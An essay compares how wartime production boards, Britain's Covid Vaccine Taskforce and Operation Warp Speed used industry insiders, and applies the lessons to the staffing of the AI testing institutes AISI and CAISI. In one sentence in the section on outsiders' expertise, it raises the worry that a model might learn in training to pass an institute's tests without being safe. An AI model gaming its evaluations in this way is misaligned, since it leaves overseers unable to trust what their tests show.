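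The possible loss of trust is harder to estimate. A sole producer has no competitors to offend, but taxpayers may resent the price, and people who suspect a deal may refuse the vaccine. Outside scrutiny can be cheap. The Truman Committee's initial $15,000 was less than two of the salaries that Nelson thought too low, and after its first investigation, into the cost of army camps, the Army revised how it awarded contracts. Nelson replied that the real harm came from businessmen staying away. That is a serious objection to making executives give up their salaries, but a much weaker one to asking them to list what they own.

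## The case for building the state's own expertise

An official who cannot check an engineer's estimate has to trust it, whatever rules the engineer must follow. Supporters of the third view therefore want governments to employ people who can check such estimates, recruited from the civil service, universities, intelligence agencies and non-profit research bodies. Companies would answer questions and hand over records, but their executives and engineers would not hold public posts.

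The journalist I. F. Stone made the wartime complaint behind this view in his 1941 book *Business as Usual*. According to the review in Partisan Review's *Democracy and the War Effort* (1941), Stone argued that big businessmen had controlled the first year of American defence production and had held back new factories for fear of being left with too much capacity after the war. He also wrote at length about the Mellon family's aluminium monopoly.

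Some of the record supports Stone. In 1939, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), a board of businessmen led by Edward Stettinius of United States Steel advised President Roosevelt that the country did not need more steel or aluminium capacity. Time reported that Stettinius later denied, as a defence commissioner, that there was any serious shortage of aluminium for defence. In 1941 the government put up $250 million for new aluminium plants because, in Time's words, all concerned had "badly under-guessed" the need. But "all concerned" presumably included officials with no stake in aluminium, so the mistake doesn't prove that businessmen were protecting their profits.

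Stone looked to factory workers for better knowledge. He backed a plan for aircraft production from the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and a scheme for industrial councils from the CIO, a union federation. Workers know a good deal about what a plant can make, though they have jobs to protect. The reviewer admired Stone's reporting but pointed out that he was relying on Roosevelt, who had appointed the businessmen, to carry out these reforms. Stone gave reasons to look beyond company executives but did not propose a body of government experts. The War Production Board created a small one the following year.

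### The Planning Committee

Donald Nelson set up the board's Planning Committee in February 1942 with three members. Its chairman, Robert Nathan, was a 33-year-old government economist. Thomas Blaisdell had taught economics and worked for several New Deal agencies, and Fred Searls was a mining engineer who had been building ammunition plants for the British and then for the US Army. Nelson's order, printed in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), gave the committee access to information in any of the board's offices and let Nathan choose his own staff. The members had no operating duties, so they had no programme of their own to defend. But they could only make recommendations, which Nelson was free to ignore.

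Nathan had learned his methods on a different problem, estimating national income, the total that the country earned in a year. In 1933 he joined the Commerce Department, where his former professor Simon Kuznets, later a Nobel laureate, was preparing the first official estimates for the United States. Nathan soon took over the work. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a non-profit body that had also studied national income, described such estimates in a wartime report as "basic" to guiding the war effort.

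In the autumn of 1940 Nathan's group worked out what the country could produce if everyone had a job, and concluded that it would need ten million more tons of steel. In Johnson's *Robert R. Nathan Oral History Interview* (2005), recorded in 1989, Nathan recalled that steelmakers still had idle mills and called the forecast crazy. By his account, they expanded only after the government threatened to build the capacity itself, and they got generous tax terms for it. He was telling the story half a century later, and he comes out well in it. But he could plausibly have been right without knowing how to make steel, because he was asking what a fully employed country would use, while the steelmakers remembered the Depression.

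The committee could use the same approach to test the whole war programme. Nathan's group first estimated total output, then subtracted the food, clothing, housing and transport that a working population needs. That left at most 40 to 45% for the military. The armed forces had tables showing how much metal went into each weapon, so the economists could convert lists of tanks and aircraft into tons of steel, aluminium and copper and compare the totals with each year's supply.

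| Billions of dollars | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | 105–110 | about 125 |
| Munitions and war construction judged feasible | 40 | 60 |
| Goals of the armed forces and other buyers, March 1942 | 62.6 | 110.1 |

The goals for 1943 came to nearly nine-tenths of expected national income, before counting soldiers' pay and food. On 17 March the committee and the board's statisticians told Nelson that the goals seemed "wholly impossible". Trying to meet them would produce new plants with no materials and large numbers of weapons that nobody could finish.

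They proposed cutting $20 billion from the goals for 1942. Their list reduced Army ordnance from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion and left aircraft unchanged, but they added, "We do not defend these cuts". They could tell from their figures that the total was too large, but not which guns the Army could do without, because that depended on how it meant to fight.

The committee could be much more specific on some industrial questions. In May its consultant, the economist Mordecai Ezekiel, reported that shipyards were short of steel plate while several mills were making far less of it than they could. He named four mills that together could add 95,000 tons a month. Some steel companies were also delivering plate to particular yards a month or more early, even though their deliveries overall were late. An outsider could find this by comparing records that no single steel company or shipyard had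 reason to put together.

The committee and businessmen disagreed mostly about how fast to stop civilian production. Nathan remembered carmakers asking for three more months to use up their spare engines. Officials gave them one month, and then the carmakers came back about carburettors and springs. In its report on conversion, the committee largely agreed with Robert Guthrie, the official who had resigned in protest. According to *Defensive War*, many orders restricting civilian manufacture soon followed once the board's branches had the report. Businessmen on the board complained of "impractical planners" who knew nothing about their trades. They had some reason to complain, since a careless conversion could do harm, as the switch from locomotives to tanks had.

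The argument with the Army was about the size of the programme. In August Kuznets, now working for the committee, found that each buying agency was still setting its goals separately and that nobody was responsible for the total. He wanted military and civilian officials to decide together what was feasible. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, objected in a letter. As Nathan remembered it, Somervell argued that industry could meet in 1943 any goals it missed in 1942, and that the report should be hidden from "the eyes of thoughtful men". Nathan replied that this was a non sequitur.

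Somervell's first argument deserved more consideration than it got, because ambitious goals can motivate people. The committee itself had advised keeping Roosevelt's target of 60,000 aircraft for 1942, partly "for psychological reasons". But an order placed too early could divert steel from more urgent uses. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history as *Defensive War*, describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy badly needed escort vessels.

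On 6 October Nathan told the War Production Board that the programme for 1943, by then $115 billion, was impossible. Generals and admirals defended their plans at later meetings but also began to cut them. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $40 billion in September to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered that year. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, concludes from the board's documents that Kuznets and Nathan had an immediate effect on war spending. Total output in 1942 was about 10%, or some $4 billion, above the level Kuznets and Nathan had called feasible, but at least $16 billion below what the armed forces and other buyers had planned.

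*Defensive War*, the official history, praises Roosevelt for setting high goals in January 1942 despite the "timorous counsels of practical and expert men". The remark was not about Nathan's group, which had worked on the figures behind those goals, or the committee, which did not yet exist. These economists had pressed for more steel than the steelmakers wanted, and a year and a half later for smaller orders than the Army wanted. The remark is still a fair warning about feasibility studies, including theirs, because the government might have got less if it had treated $40 billion as a ceiling.

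It is harder to say how much the committee added to production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that central planning explains much of the rise in munitions output. They attribute it largely to the time factories take to build and to coordination through the market. Their argument is mainly about the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium from 1943. The committee had recommended a similar system, but Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, turned competing proposals into a working plan with help from car engineers and British advisers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's argument casts less doubt on the committee's other achievement, persuading the government to stop ordering more than the country could make.

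### A permanent AI institute

The committee's influence depended on Nelson. In early 1943 the board placed it under one vice-chairman and then another, and its members decided to resign. The board abolished it in June. Writers who want stronger AI institutes worry that CAISI, the American testing centre, has the same weakness.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in 2026 that CAISI had excellent technical staff but that nobody was legally required to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested a leading Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department took the model offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A legal mandate would make it harder to sideline or close, and the greater security might help it recruit.

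The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up that month, would give the centre such a mandate. It would also raise the centre's annual funding from about $15 million, which includes part of a temporary loan, to $20 million. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, moved the centre out of NIST (the measurement agency) and had it license the auditors of AI models. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department altogether, because that department exists to promote economic growth.

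These proposals would make the centre more secure, but they alone would not end its reliance on what people learn at the labs. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as intended. A strict version of the third view would rule out hiring someone like him. A looser version would accept people who had left industry for good, put them on the public payroll and have them teach colleagues who had never worked at a lab. An AI institute could probably adopt only the looser version quickly.

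Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has drawn more on intelligence and universities. Beaumont, its former interim director, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, Summerfield came from Oxford, and the academic Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board. People with an intelligence background can judge whether a model would help someone break into a network, because they know how such attacks work. University researchers can run experiments on whether conversations with a model change people's opinions, which AISI studies under the name "human influence".

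Work of this kind requires access to a finished model and knowledge of the harm in question, but little experience of training models. It can produce useful results. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI's former lab staff and its much larger budget may each partly explain the difference.

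### Can outsiders learn enough, and will they stay?

Searls and Nathan were both outsiders who became useful quickly, but each started from a neighbouring subject. Searls was already an accomplished engineer when he started on munitions, though according to Time he knew nothing about ammunition "except that it was supposed to explode". By early 1942 the Army valued him so highly that it refused to give him up and made him do both jobs. Nathan's group could judge the war programme within weeks because economists had spent years learning to measure national income. A government that wants to rely on outsiders has to support such subjects before an emergency, without knowing which ones it will need.

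Supporters of public expertise also expect independence from industry to improve judgement, but public servants have loyalties too. Many of the worst excesses of 1942 came from supply officers fighting for their own programmes, and *Full Tide of War* calls such men "passionate, tricky, and ill-balanced". Nathan took part in the struggle too. On Monday nights he met a group of fellow officials, known as the "goon squad", to discuss colleagues they suspected of hurting the programme or seeking personal gain. An AI institute could have similar problems. It would have a reason to find dangers if its budget grew when ministers were frightened, and a reason to play them down if it belonged to a department that promotes industry.

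Nathan's career suggests that public employers can keep good people when the pay gap is small. In the 1930s he left the Commerce Department for a job with a state relief board at $3,600 a year, and refused to come back for $3,200. The department found him a higher grade, and he returned. The pay gap between AISI and the labs is far too large to close that way. But when Nathan left the War Production Board for the Army in 1943, he was tired of fights over authority, and a secure mandate might have done more to keep him than a pay rise.

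The most serious objection is that people learn to train frontier models almost entirely inside the labs. Nathan could check the war programme without knowing how to build a tank because there were records of steel and copper that an economist could add up. He could also bargain with the carmakers over a few months of production because a mistake would have wasted only some spare parts. If a lab says an extra safety measure would delay its next model by three months, an official who has only tested finished models may not know whether the true figure is three days. Such an official also cannot easily tell whether a model is safe or has merely learned in training to pass the sort of test the institute uses.

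Better access would help with part of this. The Planning Committee had a right to the War Production Board's records, and thousands of plants had to report to the board. AISI depends on what companies agree to share, although it describes its collaborations as giving it "privileged access to their development approaches". A legal right to training records would let outsiders study much that they now have to take on trust, once they knew which records to ask for. AISI's staff could also train smaller models themselves, using some of the more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing to which it has priority access. That would teach them most of the steps and many of the ways training goes wrong. But some problems may appear only at the largest scale, and a government would still need someone who had seen those problems at a lab.

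## Did insiders make the programmes faster?

Nearly everyone who wants insiders in a crash programme, with or without strict rules, expects them to save time. Programmes that hired them did move fast. American factories built about eight times as many military aircraft in 1942 as in 1940, and Britain gave its first Covid-19 vaccination less than nine months after its first lockdown began. But some of this speed would have come without the insiders, because the programmes also had enormous budgets and unusual legal powers, and the vaccine programmes could draw on decades of research.

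### War production before and after Pearl Harbor

President Roosevelt began bringing executives into defence production in May 1940, when he set up the National Defense Advisory Commission. The Office of Production Management (OPM) took over most of its work in January 1941, and the War Production Board (WPB) replaced OPM a year later.

| Year | Main agency | Military aircraft built |
|---|---|---|
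| 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission | about 6,000 |
| 1941 | OPM | about 19,000 |
| 1942 | WPB | about 48,000 |
| 1943 | WPB | about 86,000 |

Executives on company pay held senior posts in all three agencies, so their presence can't by itself explain why output was so much higher in 1942. The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had settled the political argument over how fast to arm. In the first half of 1942 the government placed more than $100 billion of military orders, roughly what the country expected to earn in the whole year. In March Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which made it a crime to violate the government's orders on scarce materials. Career officials in those posts would have had the same money and powers.

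OPM was also not as slow as its reputation suggests. Aircraft output more than tripled in 1941, growing faster than in either of the next two years. But it had started so low that the country was still poorly armed at the end of the year, and car plants were still making more than three million cars a year for civilians. Factories also take a long time to build. If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right that this explains much of the rise in munitions, many of the weapons of 1942 and 1943 came from plants that executives had helped to plan in 1940 and 1941, and it would be unfair to judge those executives by what the country produced while they were in office.

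Their mistakes also had delayed effects. Knudsen and his colleagues at OPM understood how to get a factory running but were much worse at judging what the whole economy would need, and a new aircraft plant can produce little without aluminium. Under the WPB the problem was the opposite, with too many orders competing for the same metal. The executives may well have saved months at individual factories, but it is much harder to show that they sped up the whole programme.

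### Seven months at the Vaccine Taskforce

The records of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) are detailed enough to separate some of these causes. The government launched the taskforce on 17 April 2020 with a board of civil servants and a separate panel of outside experts. One of those experts told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the early taskforce had been at risk of becoming "a talking shop", and that it gained a clear mission only when Kate Bingham and her deputy, Clive Dix, arrived.

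The prime minister appointed Bingham on 6 May. Dix, who had been a research director at Glaxo and had run several biotech companies, offered to help the same day. In *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD*, Dix (2025) described recruiting a small team of vaccine specialists through personal contacts within weeks. They started work at once, though some waited weeks for a contract.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes how the taskforce chose which vaccines to pursue. The taskforce started with about 190 vaccines in development worldwide and dropped any that could not begin clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50. It then considered what kind of immunity each might give and whether the company could deliver, and cut the list to 23. It began detailed checks on 12 of those and opened negotiations with six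 companies. By 8 December the government had signed five contracts, for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion.

| Vaccine | Doses (millions) | Preliminary terms | Contract | First used in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 100 | 17 May 2020 | August 2020 | 4 January 2021 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 40 | 20 July 2020 | October 2020 | 8 December 2020 |
| Novavax | 60 | 14 August 2020 | October 2020 | September 2022 |
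| Valneva | 60 | 14 September 2020 | September 2020 | Never |
| Moderna | 7 | 16 November 2020 | November 2020 | April 2021 |

The preliminary dates come from *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), in which the government assessed its own results. The review tends to date a deal from the day the two sides agreed outline terms, which makes the taskforce look faster than the contract dates do. Even so, Britain had its first contract less than four months after Bingham's appointment and its first vaccination after seven months. The business department had hoped for a vaccine within 12 to 18 months, and developing one normally takes at least ten years.

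Much of that ten years' work was already done. The government had funded Oxford University's vaccine technology since 2016, and scientists who had worked on two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, already knew a lot about how to design a vaccine against Covid. Hallett published the Covid inquiry's report on vaccines in April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she listed the causes of the programme's success, starting with decades of research and then Britain's clinical research system, its existing scientific networks, the taskforces, the government's willingness to risk money and the regulator's new way of working. She praised the VTF in particular but did not estimate how much each cause had contributed.

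The Oxford vaccine also complicates the case for Bingham's team. Oxford and AstraZeneca announced their partnership on 30 April, six days before her appointment. Dix testified that the business department and the original expert panel had already decided to fund the vaccine and help AstraZeneca get the licence. Dix's specialists examined it afterwards and advised the government to continue. Bingham's team usually gets the credit, but it did not identify the vaccine behind the largest order in the table. Insiders may still have played a part, since the original panel included people from industry.

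### Money, ministers and the regulator

Paying for factories and trials before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked saved the most time. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that waiting for the trial results before investing in manufacturing would have added a year. By December 2020 the government had promised £914 million upfront. Only one of the five contracts provided for a full refund if the vaccine was not approved, and two provided for no refund.

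Any government with enough money could have done this. Insiders may have made it easier for ministers to agree, since a venture capitalist like Bingham is used to investing in companies that mostly fail. But ministers made the decision, and the American government was doing the same thing at the time. Drug companies took risks too. The review notes that many began development and manufacturing before any government had signed a contract, because they could see how much a successful vaccine would be worth.

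Getting permission to spend was the slowest part of the process inside government. Bingham's team sent its business case to the department in June, but the Treasury did not approve it until 11 September. In July Bingham complained to Cat Little, a senior Treasury official, that the taskforce had not received money even for its daily work. Little replied that most approvals had taken only a day or two. Both could have been right, because quick answers to individual requests would not have helped much while the main budget was still unapproved.

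A panel of four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, largely solved the problem by meeting and making decisions on the spot. It began work on 27 August. The government signed its contract with AstraZeneca the next day, more than three months after the outline terms, which suggests that approval had been delaying the contract. The business department also cut the time its own investment committee took from four weeks to between seven and nine days.

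Bingham had pressed for faster decisions, and took the job on condition that she had a dedicated budget and a direct line to the prime minister. An official with less standing might not have got them. But the procedures were the government's own, and the National Audit Office noted that the department had already used the same shortened process for projects related to leaving the European Union. Dix credited the ministerial panel to Nick Elliott, the taskforce's director general, who had come from the private sector after a career in the army and in programme management.

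The staff are hard to sort into insiders and officials, as Elliott's career shows. Ruth Todd, who managed the programme, and Madeleine McTernan, who led the negotiations, were civil servants who had spent much of their careers in private business, though not as vaccine makers. In December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff, including 79.9 from outside the civil service, not all of whom came from drug companies. Bingham told the inquiry that the civil servants had handled contracts, spending and project management very well.

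The medicines regulator also saved time. It normally waited for a company's complete application, but its head, June Raine, told companies to send their data as soon as they had it. By the time the last trial results arrived, her staff had read the rest. The regulator was outside the taskforce, and Dix, who could be scathing about civil servants, called it "fiercely independent".

### Operation Warp Speed

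The American programme began on 15 May 2020, nine days after Bingham's appointment. Its chief adviser, the former drug-company executive Moncef Slaoui, and his colleagues built a portfolio of six vaccines. Two were mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a harmless piece of the coronavirus. Two delivered their instructions inside a different, disabled virus, and two contained a protein from the coronavirus.

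American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's on 18 December and Johnson & Johnson's on 27 February 2021. This was extraordinarily fast for a programme that was seven months old in December, but the programme missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Manufacturers had released fewer than 70 million by the end of that month.

It is not obvious how much Slaoui contributed to the first two authorisations. Moderna had begun testing its vaccine on people in March, in partnership with government scientists, and had a large federal grant by April. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine. The advance order it signed in July for 100 million doses guaranteed a buyer but did not speed up its research. The industry recruits probably mattered more after that, because people who have scaled up a vaccine before know which problems to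 expect. The companies then had to enlarge their trials and go from making small batches to making millions of doses while suppliers were running short of materials.

But in America too, the government had a power that no expert could supply. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, let it move vaccine makers to the front of the queue for supplies. The law also worried other buyers. Bingham told the inquiry that in July 2020, shortly before Britain announced its terms with Pfizer, the White House threatened to use it to requisition the company's American output. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech said they could resist if Britain first made a binding promise to protect them against legal claims. The British government produced the wording within 24 hours. The industry knowledge of Bingham's team helped, because the team had insisted that no company would sell without such protection, but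 only the government could make the promise.

### The AI institutes

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced what became Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), with £100 million and almost no AI researchers. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and now has more than 100. In June 2024, about 14 months after the announcement, Anthropic gave it the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release.

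The American institute, now CAISI, followed a similar path with far less money. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, and it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November it published its first pre-release test, conducted jointly with the British institute on an updated version of the same Claude model. Getting from announcement to published test took about a year, slightly less than it took the British institute, though by then the Americans could learn from the British.

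These dates are weak evidence of whether insiders made the programmes faster, because both institutes were waiting for the companies as well as for staff. Neither could test an unreleased model until a lab agreed to hand it over, and the labs were under political pressure to do so after Sunak's AI summit in November 2023. Former lab employees may have made negotiations with the labs easier. But the British institute had people working on model testing before Irving arrived in April 2024.

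The speed of a testing body is also harder to measure than that of a vaccine programme, which can count doses. An institute can publish a test quickly and miss the most dangerous thing the model can do. AISI's lead over CAISI in finding vulnerabilities doesn't show that insiders made it faster, because AISI has much more money and both have employed former lab staff. Neither country set up a second institute for comparison, with the same money and access but only academics and career officials. The case that lab recruits made AISI faster therefore rests mainly on their knowledge. It's plausible that people who have trained large models can design a useful test in weeks where newcomers would need months, but the dates alone cannot confirm it.

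### No comparison group

None of these programmes can be compared with an identical one run without insiders, such as a War Production Board without executives or a vaccine taskforce without Kate Bingham. The best available substitute is to look at other countries, or other parts of the same government, that attempted something similar with different people.

The European Union is one candidate. Officials led its vaccine negotiations, on behalf of 27 governments.

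| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms with AstraZeneca | 17 May 2020 | 20 May 2020 | 14 August 2020 |
| Terms with Pfizer-BioNTech | 20 July 2020 | 22 July 2020 | 11 November 2020 |
| First vaccination outside trials | 8 December 2020 | 14 December 2020 | Late December 2020 |

The two countries with industry people in senior posts agreed both deals at almost the same time, and the European Union was three to four months behind. That fits the theory that insiders save time. But the European Commission also had to keep 27 governments together, which would have slowed even an experienced negotiator. And a lead of nearly four months on the Pfizer terms shrank to less than three weeks by the first vaccination, because everyone had to wait for the same trial to finish. The early deals helped Britain more in the following months, when vaccine was scarce and, according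 to the review, the countries that had signed first got the earliest supplies.

Britain's search for Covid-19 drugs is in some ways a closer comparison, since it took place under the same ministers and Treasury. At the end of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearings on vaccines and drugs, a lawyer for one of the groups taking part said the drugs programme had been slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, which had "the highest possible priority, independence and funding". Yet the drugs programme had an insider too. Eddie Gray, a former drug-company executive, chaired the taskforce on antiviral drugs and was frustrated by how long funding approvals took. His experience suggests that an insider without a protected budget and direct access to the prime minister may not be much faster than anyone else.

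The drugs programme also had a quick success that didn't depend on insiders. Academics at Oxford set up RECOVERY, a large trial in ordinary NHS hospitals, in March 2020, and by June had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, prevented deaths. Hallett gives an estimate of 22,000 lives saved in Britain by March 2021. The researchers were testing existing drugs, so they didn't have to invent or mass-produce anything. Experience of running trials was enough for that job, and universities and the NHS had plenty of it.

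Bingham had considered taking on drugs as well as vaccines. She decided against most of the drug work because the RECOVERY trial was going well, the business and health departments were fighting over the rest, and too many people were already involved. Keeping the taskforce's job narrow probably helped it move faster. An experienced official could have made the same decision, though perhaps not against the wishes of two departments.

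### Where insiders saved time

The clearest gains in speed came from judging whether a company or laboratory could do what it claimed. In June 2020 Dix's team examined a vaccine from Imperial College London that the government was already funding. The team thought it unlikely to succeed, mainly because it lacked a large drug company's backing and a proper supply chain, and recommended withdrawing the money. Todd's office asked a consultancy to check the team's work. According to Dix, the consultants had little expertise in life sciences and took another six months to reach the same conclusion. The vaccine's trials later failed.

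This is the closest any of the programmes came to an experiment, because insiders and outsiders considered the same question. However, Dix was a party to the dispute he described, and the consultants may have been slow because nobody had asked them to hurry. They were also generalists, and a team of academic vaccine scientists might have been much quicker. Still, six months was nearly the whole of Bingham's time in office.

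Moderna was a harder test, because this time the insiders were resisting ministers. Dix learned that the prime minister, the health secretary and the Treasury supported a contract that was ready to sign. Britain would have paid several hundred million pounds, with no refund, for vaccine due in September 2020. Dix's team thought Moderna had too little manufacturing capacity to deliver before spring 2021, and he refused to endorse the deal despite what he described as considerable pressure. Britain signed a smaller contract in November and first used the vaccine in April 2021.

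The team was clearly right about September, since no Western regulator had approved a Covid-19 vaccine by then. But Britain may still have lost time by waiting. Americans were receiving Moderna's vaccine in December 2020, and an earlier British contract might have brought some doses before April, though the company might have sent its early output to larger customers instead. The insiders therefore kept the government from paying for a promise that could not be met, but they may also have delayed its supply of a working vaccine by a few weeks.

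The choice of the whole portfolio is harder to assess. The taskforce estimated in its business case that any single vaccine had a 5 to 10% chance of success. A simple calculation shows how much good selection could have helped, assuming that each vaccine's success was independent of the others'. The taskforce was aiming for roughly that independence when it bought several different types.

| Chance that each vaccine works | At least one of 7 works | At least one of 12 works |
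|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 72% |
| 20% | 79% | 93% |

Buying 12 average vaccines instead of seven would raise the chance of having at least one that works from 52% to 72%. Buying seven that were each twice as likely to work would raise it to 79%. The department expected each vaccine to cost £294 million on average, so five more would have cost about £1.5 billion. On these figures, specialists who could double each vaccine's chance of working would have been worth more than the five extra vaccines.

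All seven of the taskforce's choices eventually won approval in Britain. If each had had a 10% chance, the chance of all seven succeeding would have been one in ten million. The original estimate was therefore far too low for these seven, either because the specialists chose so well or because the virus was easy to vaccinate against. The perfect record also slightly overstates the specialists' success. In February 2021, when Dix was chair, the government agreed outline terms for another vaccine, from CureVac, which the company withdrew later that year after disappointing trials. Three of the original seven won approval only in 2022, too late for the taskforce's goal of protecting the most vulnerable people by the middle of 2021.

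Other buyers chose much the same vaccines. Slaoui's six were all among Britain's seven, and the European Union eventually bought those six too, along with CureVac's. The choice was still not easy in May 2020, when no regulator had ever approved the technology used in the two mRNA vaccines. By the autumn, a competent team of officials could probably have drawn up a similar list, but the specialists could do it by July. They finished their report on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 15 July, and Britain agreed terms with the companies five days later.

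The National Audit Office could not determine how good the taskforce's choices of vaccine were. Its remit did not include judging value for money, and the taskforce had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made it hard to compare those it chose with those it rejected. Officials explained that ministers had made decisions one at a time as information came in. Bingham thought it "completely ridiculous" for auditors to spend five months examining a taskforce she led for about seven. But keeping simple scores along the way would have taken the specialists very little effort and given later governments better evidence of how much their expertise helped.

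In manufacturing, the quick results came from adapting what already existed. Alexandra Jones, an official who helped to set up the taskforce, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Britain had little vaccine manufacturing before the pandemic and none for mRNA. Companies in the industry began discussing how to scale up production in February 2020, before the government asked them to. Later Ian McCubbin, a manufacturing expert on Bingham's team, could ring their managers and ask for favours. The taskforce paid to put larger tanks into an existing plant in Oxford, which later made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. A factory in Wales put more than 87 million doses into vials.

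The new buildings did much less for the emergency. The business department put £93 million into opening a vaccine centre in Oxfordshire a year early, but by August 2020 it expected to gain only two or three months. Officials had planned that investment before Bingham arrived, but her team's own business case included another centre, in Essex, which cost £127 million. The pandemic response needed neither centre. They were reasonable insurance when nobody knew which vaccines would work or whether other countries would block exports, but industry experience did not make a new factory quick to build.

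Insiders contributed least to giving people the vaccine. After changes to the taskforce in June 2020, Public Health England, which ran the country's other vaccination programmes with the NHS, warned that the taskforce's senior boards did not always include anyone with experience of giving vaccines. The two organisations were not regularly represented at senior level until September. By August they and the health department had each set up a board to plan the same campaign. The auditors did not report that this delayed anyone's vaccination, and the NHS gave the first dose six days after the regulator approved the vaccine.

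## Do officials from an industry favour it?

An insider may get a contract signed three months sooner, but with the wrong company. Critics of the dollar-a-year men and of Operation Warp Speed suspected that insiders favour their own industry, but they gave different reasons. Officials may have a current financial interest, such as shares or a company salary, they may hope for a job in the industry later, or they may simply have an outlook they learned while working in it.

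Each cause should leave its own pattern in an official's decisions.

| Cause of bias | Who would benefit | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Money held now | The firm that pays the official, or whose shares the official owns | Officials with a stake decide similar cases differently from colleagues without one, and the gap closes when they sell |
| A job hoped for later | Firms that might hire the official | Officials are lenient towards likely employers and not towards other firms |
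| An outlook learned in the trade | The whole trade, including the old firm's rivals | The leniency outlasts any financial tie, and officials from other backgrounds don't share it |

A decision in favour of an official's old firm is weak evidence of favouritism by itself, because the firm may have made the best offer. Patent offices and drug regulators decide thousands of similar cases, so researchers can compare officials who have ties to a firm with officials who don't. The evidence from the war production boards consists mostly of single episodes, in which motives are much harder to establish.

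### Aluminium in 1941

Until 1941 the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American producer of new aluminium. Defence officials relied on its estimates of how much it could supply, and Edward Stettinius denied that there was a serious shortage. Early in 1941 the Office of Production Management (OPM) had to ration the metal.

The Truman Committee reported on the shortage that June. It found that Alcoa had persuaded officials that supplies were adequate, partly to keep competitors out of the business, and that OPM had accepted this too easily. Time recalled the charge by Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, that the United States might lose the war "because of the recalcitrance of the Aluminum Company of America". Ickes was a long-standing opponent of the company, but the estimates had been far too low for wartime needs. American plants made about 187,000 tonnes of new aluminium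 in 1940 and about 835,000 in 1943.

The officials' motive is harder to understand than Alcoa's. Stettinius came from the steel industry, and an aluminium monopoly did not particularly benefit a steelmaker. He had also seen no need for more steel, which was consistent with his view on aluminium. The Depression had taught much of heavy industry to fear idle plants more than shortages, and that outlook would explain both mistakes. Ignorance would also explain them, since a career official with only one company to ask would probably have got the same answer and believed it.

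Another businessman, Richard Reynolds, doubted Alcoa. His company made foil, and in 1940 he called for far more aluminium capacity and went into production himself with a federal loan. He stood to gain if he was right, and Alcoa if officials thought he was wrong. For several months the government mostly followed Alcoa's advice.

The government may also have treated Reynolds worse as a borrower. The Truman Committee said in its 1944 annual report that the government had lent $25 million to Alcoa's Canadian sister company at 2% interest without collateral, but had charged Reynolds 4% and taken a first mortgage. On $25 million, the difference in rates comes to $500,000 a year. This is a better comparison than most in the wartime evidence, since the lender and the metal were the same. But a newcomer is a riskier borrower than an established producer, and a big company can get favourable terms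 even if none of the officials used to work there.

### The Guthrie affair

Complaints that factories were slow to convert from civilian goods to munitions were aimed much more directly at insiders. *Converting Industry* (1942) is the transcript of a conference on conversion that the War Production Board (WPB) held for the editors and publishers of business papers on 13 February 1942. Nelson spoke on why industry had to convert, and Philip Reed explained the procedure. Reed ran the Bureau of Industry Branches, in which each branch dealt with a group of industries. He had been chairman of General Electric, which made refrigerators and radios as well as military equipment.

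A month later, as Nelson was finishing his first 60 days in charge, branch head Robert Guthrie resigned. Guthrie, whom Time described as chief of the textile, clothing and equipage division, said that the dollar-a-year men at the WPB were generally holding back all-out conversion.

His resignation led to two congressional inquiries. May (1942), in *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, interim report*, gave the House a 12-page account of the resignation from a special committee on military affairs. Truman (1942), in *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, additional [reports]*, discussed the charges at greater length. Its most important examples came from outside Guthrie's own division, in the industries under the Consumers' Durable Goods Branch, which made long-lasting household goods such as refrigerators. A factory that kept making these goods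 used up metal, and its workers were not learning to make anything the Army needed.

The branches had a reasonable defence for going slowly. If a branch stopped production of a civilian product before the Army had an order ready for the factory, skilled workers went idle and might leave. Delay alone was therefore not a sign of bias, and Guthrie's charge would be right only if the branches waited longer than the lack of military orders justified.

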